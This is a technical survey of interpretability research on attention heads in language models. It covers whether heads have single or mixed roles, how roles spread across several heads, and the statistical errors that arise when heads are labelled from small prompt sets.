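The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has three behaviours, and the evidence favours keeping two of them apart, although both involve pieces of a split string ("1" and "776", "interpret" and "ability"). A broader role, "attends from a later piece to the first piece", would cover both. However, Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way. Neither the broader role nor the narrower label "years" explains this cutoff. A date limit could be added to the "years" label, but it would make no sense for split words. The two behaviours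 also form separate clusters.

The same researchers reached the opposite conclusion about a head in the middle layers, which seems to serve one role across several tasks. Earlier work studied it on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. On ordinary text, it also helps with sentiment classification and with dialogue between two speakers, and different features are active in each case. Its OV circuit always copies what is stored at the attended token, and its QK circuit always seems to match a token the model has marked as relevant with a position about to use it. A count of features or tasks would still make this head look very entangled.

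The head's weights provide evidence for this. In the residual stream, the feature for "correct answer" is nearly at right angles to features that mark other kinds of relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The head's attention therefore responds to them similarly, even if researchers give them different names. When Luger and colleagues did the same analysis for the years behaviour of the line-width head, the most closely matched features were all about years.

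Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one role, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and could not state the role precisely enough to test it across the whole dataset. Broad descriptions are generally hard to test. Almost any observation is consistent with "copies relevant content". "Selects items by meaning" is easier to test because it implies that the head should fail on rhymes, and Sharma and colleagues found such a failure.

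Researchers can't yet count the roles of some heads at either level. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country although one was foreign. In one middle-layer head of the same model, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city in 98 percent of the sentences. In ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples don't clearly fit this pattern, and some have nothing to do with places. The researchers think they have found part of what the head does with places, but they can't say how that part relates to the rest.

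A finer description can also reveal differences between heads that share a label. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, head 1 and head 5, which look redundant if induction is a single role. Kissane and colleagues varied how many tokens before the predicted one were repeated. With one repeated token, head 5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 1 scored below 0.3. With two or more, head 1 scored above 0.7. They then took real passages with longer repeats and changed one token so that the match was only one token long. Head 1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43. If induction is divided into short and long matches, head 1 is selective for long ones. Head 5 responds to both, though Kissane and colleagues found that it mostly does short-match induction in ordinary text.

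Anyone reporting an estimate such as "90 percent of heads are entangled" therefore needs to say how broadly they defined the roles. Kissane and colleagues' figure refers to groups of features that one annotator recognised as related. It is reasonable evidence that most heads in GPT-2 small don't fit a narrow label, but much weaker evidence that no broader description would fit them.

Luger and colleagues propose a test that would depend less on such groupings. They would replace the line-width head with three new heads, each limited to one behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original output. If they do, the three behaviours are separable in the network itself. The researchers suspect that the answer-selection head is a single complex unit that could not be split this way.

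## When one role is spread over several heads

Luger and colleagues propose splitting a head into parts. This helps when one head has several roles, but not when several heads share one role, because no single head then contains the whole role. A transformer can easily learn to spread a role over several heads, since training depends on the heads' combined output in a layer, not on how much each head contributes.

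### Why training leaves the division open

Because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, the loss depends on those outputs only through that sum. For every head $k$ in the layer,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^k(x)_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{\text{new}}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so at a given position every head's output gets the same correction. The heads still develop differently, because they start from different random weights and attend to different tokens. But any two ways of dividing the work among the heads have the same loss if the heads' outputs add up to the same sum.

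At "sat" in the text "Yesterday the cat sat", a layer could both attend to "cat" to record which word came before and attend to "Yesterday" to record that the sentence is about the past. If the two attention patterns are $P_1$ and $P_2$, and their write maps (the products $W_O W_V$) are $M_1$ and $M_2$, the layer's total output is $P_1M_1 + P_2M_2$, applied to the tokens' vectors.

The obvious solution gives each role its own head. Here is another:

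| | Attention pattern | Write map |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | $0.75P_1 + 0.25P_2$ | $1.5M_1 - 0.5M_2$ |
| Head B | $0.25P_1 + 0.75P_2$ | $-0.5M_1 + 1.5M_2$ |

For any pair of positions, an attention pattern is just a number that multiplies the write map, so we can multiply out the brackets as in ordinary algebra:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}&\quad 1.125\,P_1M_1 - 0.375\,P_1M_2 + 0.375\,P_2M_1 - 0.125\,P_2M_2\\
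\text{B:}&\quad {-0.125}\,P_1M_1 + 0.375\,P_1M_2 - 0.375\,P_2M_1 + 1.125\,P_2M_2\\
\text{Sum:}&\quad P_1M_1 + P_2M_2
\end{aligned}$$

The term $P_1M_2$ is the output of the tense map when it is applied to "cat". Neither role requires this term, and both it and $P_2M_1$ cancel in the sum. Later layers receive the same vector from both solutions, so the model's predictions are identical.

The two solutions would get very different labels. In the first, one head attends only to the previous word and the other only to "Yesterday", so both look selective. In the second, each head divides its attention between the two targets and writes through a mixture of both maps, so both look entangled. Ablating a head in the first solution deletes one role and leaves the other intact. Ablating head A in the second leaves only B's line, which lacks the first role and contains two unwanted terms that no longer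 cancel.

Nothing is special about 0.75. If head A attends with $pP_1 + (1-p)P_2$ and head B with the reverse, the total is unchanged when head A writes through

$$\frac{p\,M_1 - (1-p)\,M_2}{2p-1}$$

and head B writes through the same expression with $M_1$ and $M_2$ swapped. With $p = 0.6$, head A's map is $3M_1 - 2M_2$. As the two patterns become more alike, the heads must write larger vectors that mostly cancel, and at $p = 0.5$ no solution exists. Many models are trained with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are unrelated and equally large, each mixed map at $p = 0.75$ is about 1.6 times as large as either. Weight decay should then favour the selective solution to some extent, even though the prediction error does not.

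### When two heads can be mixed

The second solution works only if softmax can produce the mixed patterns. To put 75 percent of its attention on "cat" and 25 percent on "Yesterday", head A must score "cat" higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, with both scores far above the rest. It can do this if its queries and keys can encode both matching rules. This becomes harder if the number of targets varies. Suppose $P_2$ instead divides its attention evenly among all the commas so far. With $n$ commas, the score for "cat" must exceed the score for each comma by $\ln(3n)$, which is 1.1 for one comma and 2.5 for four. But each score depends on only one query and one key, so it can't reflect the number of commas unless an earlier layer has already written that count into the residual stream.

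Each mixed write map must also fit through the head's bottleneck, which is 64 numbers wide in GPT-2 small, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can carry) can be at most 64. The rank of a mixture of two unrelated maps is the sum of their ranks. If $M_1$ has rank 20 and $M_2$ has rank 30, the mixture has rank 50 and fits. If both have rank 50, the mixture has rank 100, and a head can only approximate it. Real heads will often meet these conditions only roughly, and the algebra shows that training can produce such mixtures but not how often it does.

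Heads can also share a role without combining it with another role. Two heads may use the same attention pattern and each carry part of the write map, so that $M = M_a + M_b$. A role that has to move more information than one head can carry must be split in this way or a similar one.

Some tasks need more than one head for a different reason. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites a result by Viswanathan that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute exclusive-or, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The limit depends on the linear classifier, because a single head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function if its vectors are large or precise enough.

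### What decides whether heads specialise

Researchers rarely know in advance which computations a language model has learned, so they can't easily tell whether several heads share a role or the role was badly described. Artificial sequences avoid this problem. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a transformer learned to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes. The residual-stream directions representing these processes overlapped almost completely at the start of training. By the end they were nearly at right angles, so a later layer could read one process without interference from the others.

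The heads don't have to separate in the same way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* used similar sequences and found that some heads specialised in one hidden factor, some combined with other heads to handle a single factor, and some contributed to several.

Which of these happened depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generated the sequences. The spectrum is the set of rates at which the influence of earlier tokens fades. If two factors fade at the same rate, one attention pattern could serve both, so there would be less reason for separate heads.

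The paper's remedy is a measure called effective subspace attention. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into one factor's subspace, the set of directions that represents that factor. The two-head example gives a simple version. Head A's write map contains 1.5 of $M_1$ and head B's contains −0.5, so the effective attention for the first role is

$$1.5\,(0.75P_1 + 0.25P_2) - 0.5\,(0.25P_1 + 0.75P_2) = P_1$$

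This recovers the original pattern, although neither head has it. The same calculation on the selective solution also gives $P_1$, so the measure doesn't depend on how the roles are divided between the heads. However, using the measure requires knowing which directions belong to which role. The researchers specify the factors themselves in the artificial setting, but they would first have to find them in a language model.

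### Attention-head superposition

Superposition originally referred to networks representing more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature a combination of neurons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed that attention layers might do the same with heads, and called this attention-head superposition.

Researchers tested whether one role can be spread over several heads, using skip-trigrams such as "keep … in mind". A skip-trigram [A] … [B] → [C] makes C likely after B if A occurred earlier. Two skip-trigrams can be incompatible for a single head, as with [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5]. A head that attends back to 0 in both cases can't produce the right answer for both, because its OV circuit receives only the vector for 0, not the token the head is attending from. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on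 random tokens in which several incompatible skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, each one was spread over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying one of these heads in isolation could be misleading.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported a simpler explanation, based on a two-head model. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the answer that would follow if 0 had occurred. The second head checks for 0.

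| Current token | Did 0 occur earlier? | First head | Second head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | raises 4 | attends to 0, writes nothing | 4 is likely |
| 1 | no | raises 4 | attends to 1, lowers 4 equally | no preference |
| 2 | yes | raises 5 | attends to 0, writes nothing | 5 is likely |

Two heads can therefore handle many of these rules without error. A researcher who tested only the first head would label it "predicts 4 after 1" and miss the condition. Trained models instead divide the rules between the heads, without separating the two jobs this cleanly.

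After finding this algorithm, the team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for their example. The discussion of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* includes a blunter version of this doubt, which is that a model can spread an algorithm over its heads without fitting in more circuits than it has room for, and the researcher may simply not have understood the algorithm. The objection seems right for this example, where there appeared to be more rules than heads because each rule was counted as a separate computation.

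A second toy model was closer to superposition in the original sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly generated five attention units, each with its own pattern and write map, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model learned how much of each unit to put into each head, using the same proportions for the patterns and for the write maps. If $w_a$ is the pair of proportions for unit $a$, the model's output contains every combination of a pattern and a write map:

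$$\sum_{a,b} (w_a \cdot w_b)\, P_a M_b$$

A perfect copy would need $w_a \cdot w_b = 0$ for every two different units, so all five directions would have to be at right angles to each other. A plane has room for only two such directions, so the unwanted terms cannot cancel exactly, unlike in the example with two roles. If the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the unwanted terms have strengths of 0.31 for neighbouring units and −0.81 for the others.

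The model can tolerate the errors if they rarely matter. In this experiment, the patterns and write maps were mostly zeros, and a final step set negative outputs to zero. Under these conditions, the five units formed an arrangement much like those found earlier for features and neurons. The researchers tended not to see superposition when the write maps were dense. They also supplied the attention patterns directly, so the model could mix them in proportions that a softmax might not produce. The experiment shows that two heads can share five units under favourable conditions, but not that this happens in language models.

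### Binding each feature to a single head

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), looked for roles shared between heads in a real language model with 18 layers. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. Each feature moves one piece of information and has its own attention pattern, a learned mixture of the original heads' patterns. For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head.

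The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues say these results made them moderately more confident in attention superposition. Their caution is reasonable, because a feature that can draw on any head has more freedom to fit the data, whether or not the model's heads share roles.

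Sharing may also extend across layers. In another test, they trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors (the short vectors produced by $W_V$) of heads in layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. A study limited to the heads in one layer could therefore miss part of a shared role.

### Low-rank sparse attention

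He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced whole attention layers with thousands of small units. A unit works like a head, except that it writes along only one direction:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_O$$

Here $z_i$ is the unit's activation at position $i$, and $w_O$ is its fixed output direction. In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer. They were trained to reproduce the original layer's output, and only the 64 most active units contributed to the output at each token.

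Most units still can't attend independently, because groups of 64 share one QK circuit, leaving 96 separate attention patterns per layer. He and colleagues used this sharing to save parameters while keeping queries and keys as wide as those of the original heads, since performance dropped sharply with narrower ones. The 96 patterns aren't just copies of the original 12, since fixing the QK circuits to the original ones raised the share of unexplained variation in the output from about 11 to 12.4 percent.

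The method finds familiar roles split into finer units, such as separate induction units for last names and for the word "you". In Llama-3.1-8B, it also finds units for arithmetic. At the end of "36+62=", three units attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. Even after the heads have been broken into units, several units share the role of reading the operand.

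He and colleagues estimated how much of each unit's output came from each original head, then counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90 percent of it. They report in the main text that about 25 percent of units are spread over several heads, but the appendix gives about half, with a quarter spread over two heads and another quarter over three or more. The main text may count only the units spread over exactly two heads. Both figures depend on the 90 percent threshold, since a unit that gets 89 percent of its output from one head still counts as spread over several.

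### Splitting the weights themselves

The units in low-rank sparse attention imitate a layer from outside. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divided the model's own weights into simple pieces. They studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Each weight matrix becomes a sum

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

in which piece $c$ reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. The method looks for pieces of which only a few are needed on any given input. It must then be possible to remove the others in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most harm, with little effect on the model's output.

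The query matrix in this decomposition covers all the heads of a layer, joined end to end, so one piece can contribute to the queries of every head. Most query and key pieces had weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads compute things together. A piece spans all the heads by default, and it can have weight in a head without noticeably changing where that head attends.

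They therefore tested one behaviour directly. Head 1 in the second layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads in the layer also attend there. In several heads, the same query piece and key piece interact most strongly at short distances. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. Ablating head 1 would have removed only part of the behaviour. This test is much better evidence for a distributed role than the weights alone.

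The heads mostly read different information from the recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues say one possible reason is that several heads together can carry more information than one. In that case, the write map would be split between heads, $M = M_a + M_b$. They avoid calling this attention-head superposition, a term they reserve for layers whose heads share more computations than there are heads. Previous-token attention spread over several heads doesn't meet that definition by itself.

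### What learned units add and what they cost

Learned units address both problems with head labels because they can represent a role that no single head contains and separate roles that share a head. The pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues also have the advantage of adding up to the original weights, and the researchers used them to edit the model by hand. Even when given up to four times as many pieces, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the researcher's settings affect these pieces less than they affect the features of other methods, which tend to multiply as more become available.

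The main drawback is that the replacement units come from a training procedure. Everyone who studies GPT-2 small works with the same 144 heads, but two teams that train replacement units may get different ones. The replacement is also inexact. In low-rank sparse attention, most units are inactive and each can write along only one direction, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. The part of the output that this method misses tends to be missed by sparse autoencoders too, so comparing the two methods won't reveal it.

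The units also may not explain why a model attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues' features combine attention patterns that the original heads have already computed. They had earlier tried to learn the patterns too, which produced some interpretable heads, but the attempt stalled because of training difficulties. Another approach, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, keeps the original heads and explains their attention. It divides each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to.

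### Why induction may still sit in single heads

He et al. point out that induction seems to be concentrated in single heads while other roles are spread over several, but they do not explain why. The conditions for mixing suggest a reason. Induction has to work for any token, so its QK and OV circuits both need many dimensions. Mixing induction with another role would require both heads to contain the token-matching machinery, and the copying map would leave little room for the other role's map.

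Jermyn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their replacement layer. In theory, penalizing the complexity of its heads would put unrelated skip-trigrams in separate heads but keep an induction feature in a single head. They designed this penalty themselves, and ordinary training may behave differently. The induction features they found drew mainly on heads already known as induction heads, often in almost identical proportions.

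A role can be more or less concentrated in one head. In Pythia 160M, head 0 in layer 5 contributes far more to induction than any other head. It scores 4.00, while the next highest scores 0.89 and head 7 in the same layer scores 0.62. Yet the unit that predicts a repeated "you" comes almost equally from heads 0 and 7.

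## How small prompt sets produce wrong labels

A head's score for a role is an average over a set of prompts, and different prompts would have given a different average. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applies this idea to circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. It treats a connection's importance as an average over every prompt that fits the task, and the measured score as an estimate of that average. Head scores should be treated as estimates too. The label "selective" or "entangled" depends on several of them, so small errors in each can add up to a wrong label.

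### The error in an average score

If $s_i$ is a head's score on prompt $i$, the average over $n$ prompts and its standard error are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores between prompts. The standard error is the typical distance between this average and the average over all relevant prompts. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors to each side.

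Suppose removing a head does 0.10 nats of damage on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between prompts. With 20 prompts, the standard error is 0.067 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so removing the head might have no average effect. With 200 prompts, the interval narrows to 0.06 to 0.14.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much such scores vary in GPT-2 small. When they intervened on each connection directly, the standard deviation between prompts was often close to half the mean, so it takes about 25 prompts to bring the standard error down to 10 percent of the mean. When they used a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and the same precision takes more than 100 prompts. These figures are for connections between components, and the scores of whole heads may vary more or less.

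### Six tests on heads that have no role

Suppose a researcher tests the 1,024 heads of a model on six roles, and none of the heads has any of them. At the 5 percent level, each test passes 5 percent of such heads by chance. If the six tests are independent, the chances for one head are

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{exactly one pass}) &= 6 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.232\\
P(\text{two or more}) &= 1 - 0.95^6 - 0.232 \approx 0.033
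\end{aligned}$$

About 238 heads pass exactly one test and look selective, and about 34 pass two or more and look entangled. If the tests were perfectly correlated, perhaps because all six prompt sets shared a flaw, about 51 heads would pass all six, and every false label would be "entangled".

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the number of false passes, because the 5 percent rate applies at any sample size, but it does make real roles easier to find. Suppose 60 of the 6,144 head-role pairs are real and the tests detect half of them. The researcher gets 30 real passes and about 304 false ones.

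The usual remedy is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those a researcher accepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts from p-values. A p-value is the chance of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the head had no effect. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

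and accepts the first $k$ results. With $q = 0.05$ and 6,144 tests, a single result needs a p-value below about 0.000008 to pass alone, while a hundred results can pass together if all are below 0.0008. When no head has a role, the procedure accepts nothing at least 95 percent of the time. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

### Heads that matter where there is nothing to decide

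The correction removes chance results, but a head can have a real effect that is unrelated to the role. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) found hundreds of such heads among the 1,600 in Qwen3-14B. The model read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It wrote each code one token at a time, so each choice, such as the code's first letter, happened at a single token. Saha Roy measured how much ablating a head lowered the model's preference for the token it had written.

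For comparison, Saha Roy took positions in ordinary prose, where the model was not choosing a code, and treated a random letter as if it were the choice. At these positions, 309 heads tested positive and 282 negative, even with the false-discovery rate controlled at 5 percent. Chance should account for about 30 of these 591 results. The others come from heads that affect the output almost anywhere.

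The tests had checked whether a head has any effect at all, which was the wrong question. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's importance at the null positions from its importance at the real choices. As a check, Saha Roy also tested one half of the null positions against the other half, which gave no discoveries. The subtraction assumes that a generic effect is equally large at the null positions and the real choices. The null positions were in prose, so a head that helps with any code-like string, whatever the choice, could still pass the corrected test.

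Random heads can also be too easy a comparison. For the first letter of a code, ablating the top 100 heads in the corrected ranking removed 1.60 times the model's original preference, enough to reverse it, while ablating 100 random heads removed only 0.09 times. But ablating the bottom 100 removed 1.57 times, because that group included heads with large generic effects. Copying the heads' outputs into another patient's summary distinguished the top group from the bottom one. The top 100 restored 0.96 of the original choice, while the bottom 100 pushed the model further away from it.

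### When the tests miss a real role

If a head has two roles, and each test independently detects its role half the time, the head will pass both tests 25% of the time, only one test 50% of the time, and neither test 25% of the time. It will therefore most likely be labelled "selective", even though it is entangled.

A test detects a true effect of about two standard errors half the time. Using more prompts shrinks the standard error, which changes the test results.

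| Prompts | Chance of detecting each role | Looks entangled | Looks selective | No role found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Twice as many | 79% | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Four times as many | 97.5% | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Counting how many tests a head passes therefore tends to make heads look more selective than they are when there are few prompts, especially heads with many roles. A head with four roles, each detected half the time, passes all four tests only once in 16 attempts on average. Two studies of the same model can report very different shares of selective heads simply because one used more prompts.

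### Why passing one test and failing another proves nothing

A head that passes the test for adding clock times and fails the test for subtracting them may have nearly the same effect on both tasks. Each test compares one effect with zero, but calling a head selective is a claim about the difference between the two effects.

To test the difference, write the prompts in pairs that share their numbers and wording and differ only in the operation. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the head's scores on the two prompts of pair $i$, the paired test uses the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$:

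$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2r\,s_a s_b$$

where $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_d$ are standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between the two scores within a pair.

Suppose there are 25 pairs of prompts, and the average damage is 0.20 nats on adding and 0.12 nats on subtracting, each with a standard deviation of 0.40 nats. The standard error of each average is then 0.08 nats. The damage on adding is significant because it is 2.5 standard errors above zero, and the threshold for 25 prompts is 2.06. The damage on subtracting is only 1.5 standard errors above zero, so it is not significant. The two averages differ by 0.08 nats, and whether that difference is significant depends on how strongly the damage on adding and the damage on subtracting are correlated across pairs.

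| Correlation within pairs | Standard error of the difference | $t$ | Difference established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.113 | 0.71 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 2.24 | yes |

The separate tests give identical results in both rows, so we can't use them to tell which row applies. When the scores within a pair are correlated, pairing also makes the comparison much more precise, because whatever makes one prompt hard usually makes the other hard too.

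Prompts for some roles have no natural pairs. A prompt about ordering dates has no obvious partner among prompts about capitals, so the researcher has to compare two independent averages, and the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{\text{SE}_a^2 + \text{SE}_b^2}$. To label a head selective over six roles, the researcher has to show in this way that the top role beats each of the other five. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the head is entangled, because the confidence interval may be wide enough to include a large difference.

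### Roles that few prompts contain

Researchers sometimes score heads on a random sample of ordinary text, so as not to decide in advance which roles to look for. If a role appears in 5 percent of contexts, 20 random prompts miss it completely with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If none of 20 prompts contains an example of a role, the role could still appear in up to about 14 percent of contexts. For a role that appears in 5 percent of contexts, it takes 59 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, and about 180 for the same chance of including five, which is still very little evidence.

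The average score is also unreliable when the role does appear. Suppose the role appears in 5 percent of prompts and the head contributes 2 nats each time and nothing otherwise, so its true average is 0.10. With 20 prompts, the measured average is zero 36 percent of the time, 0.10 38 percent of the time, and 0.20 or more 26 percent of the time. A cutoff of 0.15 would therefore reject the head about three-quarters of the time and otherwise accept it with a score at least twice the true value.

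When a head's features suggest a behaviour, writing prompts for that behaviour is a much more efficient way to find a rare role than adding random prompts. Kissane and colleagues did this for the characters after "pic.twitter.com/". The random sample is still useful for estimating how often the head performs the role in ordinary text.

### Fifty prompts from five templates

Researchers often generate prompts by filling names or numbers into a few templates. Prompts from the same template tend to have similar scores, so each new one adds less information than a prompt from a new template. If each template supplies $m$ prompts, and the scores within a template have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth

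$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty prompts from five templates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth $50/5.5$, or about nine.

| Templates | Prompts from each | Total | Worth at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Running ten times as many prompts from the same five templates adds less information than one more independent prompt would. Using ten templates instead of five nearly doubles the information without extra computation.

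Treating the 50 prompts as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.3, so roughly 40 percent of heads with no role pass a test at the nominal 5 percent level. At that rate, the six tests above would make more than three quarters of the 1,024 heads look entangled.

A simple correction is to average the scores within each template and test the template averages. With five templates, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level rises from about 2 standard errors to 2.78. A sign-flip test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can't reach the 5 percent level with five templates. The test flips the signs of the averages in every combination, and there are only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

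### Why the top of a ranking looks too good

The top-ranked head probably has a high true score, but chance in the choice of prompts has probably also raised its measured score. If 1,024 heads all have a true score of zero and a standard error of 0.05 nats, the highest measured score will be about 0.16 nats on average, but the same head should average zero on new prompts.

When true scores differ, the top heads keep part of their lead. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true scores across heads, and $\mu$ their mean. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, the expected true score of a head with a measured score of $\bar{s}$ is

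$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}\,(\bar{s} - \mu)$$

When the standard error of a head's score is as large as the real spread between heads, half of a top head's lead is due to luck. With four times as many prompts, only a fifth of the lead is due to luck.

Selectivity scores are inflated in a second way because the researcher also picks each head's best role. If a head has exactly the same effect on six roles, the margin between its highest and second-highest measured scores still can't be negative, and it averages 0.63 standard errors when the errors are independent. Among a thousand such heads, the largest margins will be several times that average.

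Using separate prompts for selection and scoring corrects both problems. The researcher chooses the heads and their top roles on one set, fixes these choices, and reports only the scores from another set. Luck on the first set then doesn't inflate the reported scores, provided that the sets don't share templates. Otherwise, a template that raised a head's score by chance will raise it again. The reported scores are less precise, because splitting a fixed supply of prompts in half makes the standard error about 1.4 times larger.

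Dahiya and Blondin (2026) follow this approach in *Copying Before Suppression*, a study of the indirect-object task. They looked for heads that make Pythia models prefer the wrong name early in training. They replaced each head's output in turn on a selection set and kept the heads whose replacement helped. They then ranked these heads on a validation set, fixed the list, and measured its effect on held-out prompts. For the replacement outputs, they used averages from a separate group of prompts that shared no names or templates with the evaluation prompts.

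Dahiya and Blondin's intervals also account for variation between templates, by resampling the templates first and then the prompts within each. Replacing the chosen heads raised the correct name's lead over the repeated name by 0.18 to 0.80 across the four models, and every interval was above zero. They then used a stricter measure, the correct name's lead over the stronger of the repeated name and a third name that wasn't in the prompt. All four estimates were still positive, but only two intervals stayed above zero, so they limit their general conclusion to the first measure.

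A researcher may also want to know whether a shortlist contains the right heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derive a bound on the error that holds for all the heads at once. It applies to a score that compares two matched prompts, such as one with many copies of a symbol and one with few. With probability $1-\delta$, the measured scores of all $H$ heads are within

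$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2H/\delta)}{n}}$$

of their true values, where $n$ is the number of independent pairs and $\nu$ limits how widely the score varies from pair to pair. For 1,024 heads and $\delta = 0.05$, $\eta$ is $4.6\,\nu/\sqrt{n}$, compared with about $2\,\nu/\sqrt{n}$ for one head chosen in advance. If the true scores of heads $m$ and $m+1$ in the ranking differ by more than $2\eta$, the measured top $m$ is certain to be correct whenever the bound holds. With 100 pairs, this takes a gap of about $0.92\,\nu$. The bound is cautious, so a ranking without such a gap may still be right.

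The repetitions were not independent in three of their four set-ups, because the order of the symbols was fixed. Every repetition therefore used the same prompt and selected the same heads. They point out that this agreement is not evidence about new prompts. In the fourth set-up, the order was random, and three repetitions selected about seven heads each. The two least similar sets had an overlap of 5/9, as two sets of seven would if they shared five heads.

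### How much changes with new prompts

Several groups have repeated an analysis on new prompts to compare the results. Méloux and colleagues did this for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in at least one. When they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times, the average overlap was 0.561, which is about what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared 72. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

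Resampling is supposed to imitate the variation between new datasets, so it is odd that it gave so much less overlap. The paraphrase figure also leaves out one of the three tasks. It seems safe to conclude that the circuits depend on the prompts, but how strongly is unclear. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This threshold is stricter for small circuits, since two six-connection circuits that share five connections have an overlap of only 0.71.

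*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much circuits varied between conditions with how much they varied between repeated draws from the same condition. Five Pythia models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. The conditions differed only in how common the tokens were in the models' training data, and the researchers drew three sets of 1,500 sequences for each condition. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average overlap of 0.366, close to the 0.385 for circuits from the same condition. With only one draw per condition, the low overlap between conditions would have looked like strong evidence that the model copies rare and common tokens differently.

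Only 1 to 2 percent of the connections that appeared in a single condition's circuits were stable across draws, compared with 57 to 82 percent of the connections shared by all conditions. The single-condition connections looked selective, but adding them to the shared ones helped other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as the condition they came from. Makou and colleagues call this apparent selectivity phantom specialization. To check that their method could detect real specialization, they trained small models that used different components for two rules, and the method found the difference.

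The same study labelled all 1,088 heads in the five models by attention, as first-token, previous-token, diffuse or "induction", which here meant attending to the earlier copy itself. Labels agreed across draws for 77 to 87 percent of heads. With so many sequences, sampling error should be small, so most of the disagreements probably involve heads close to a cutoff. A head whose true score is exactly at the cutoff will pass about half the time, however many prompts the researcher uses.

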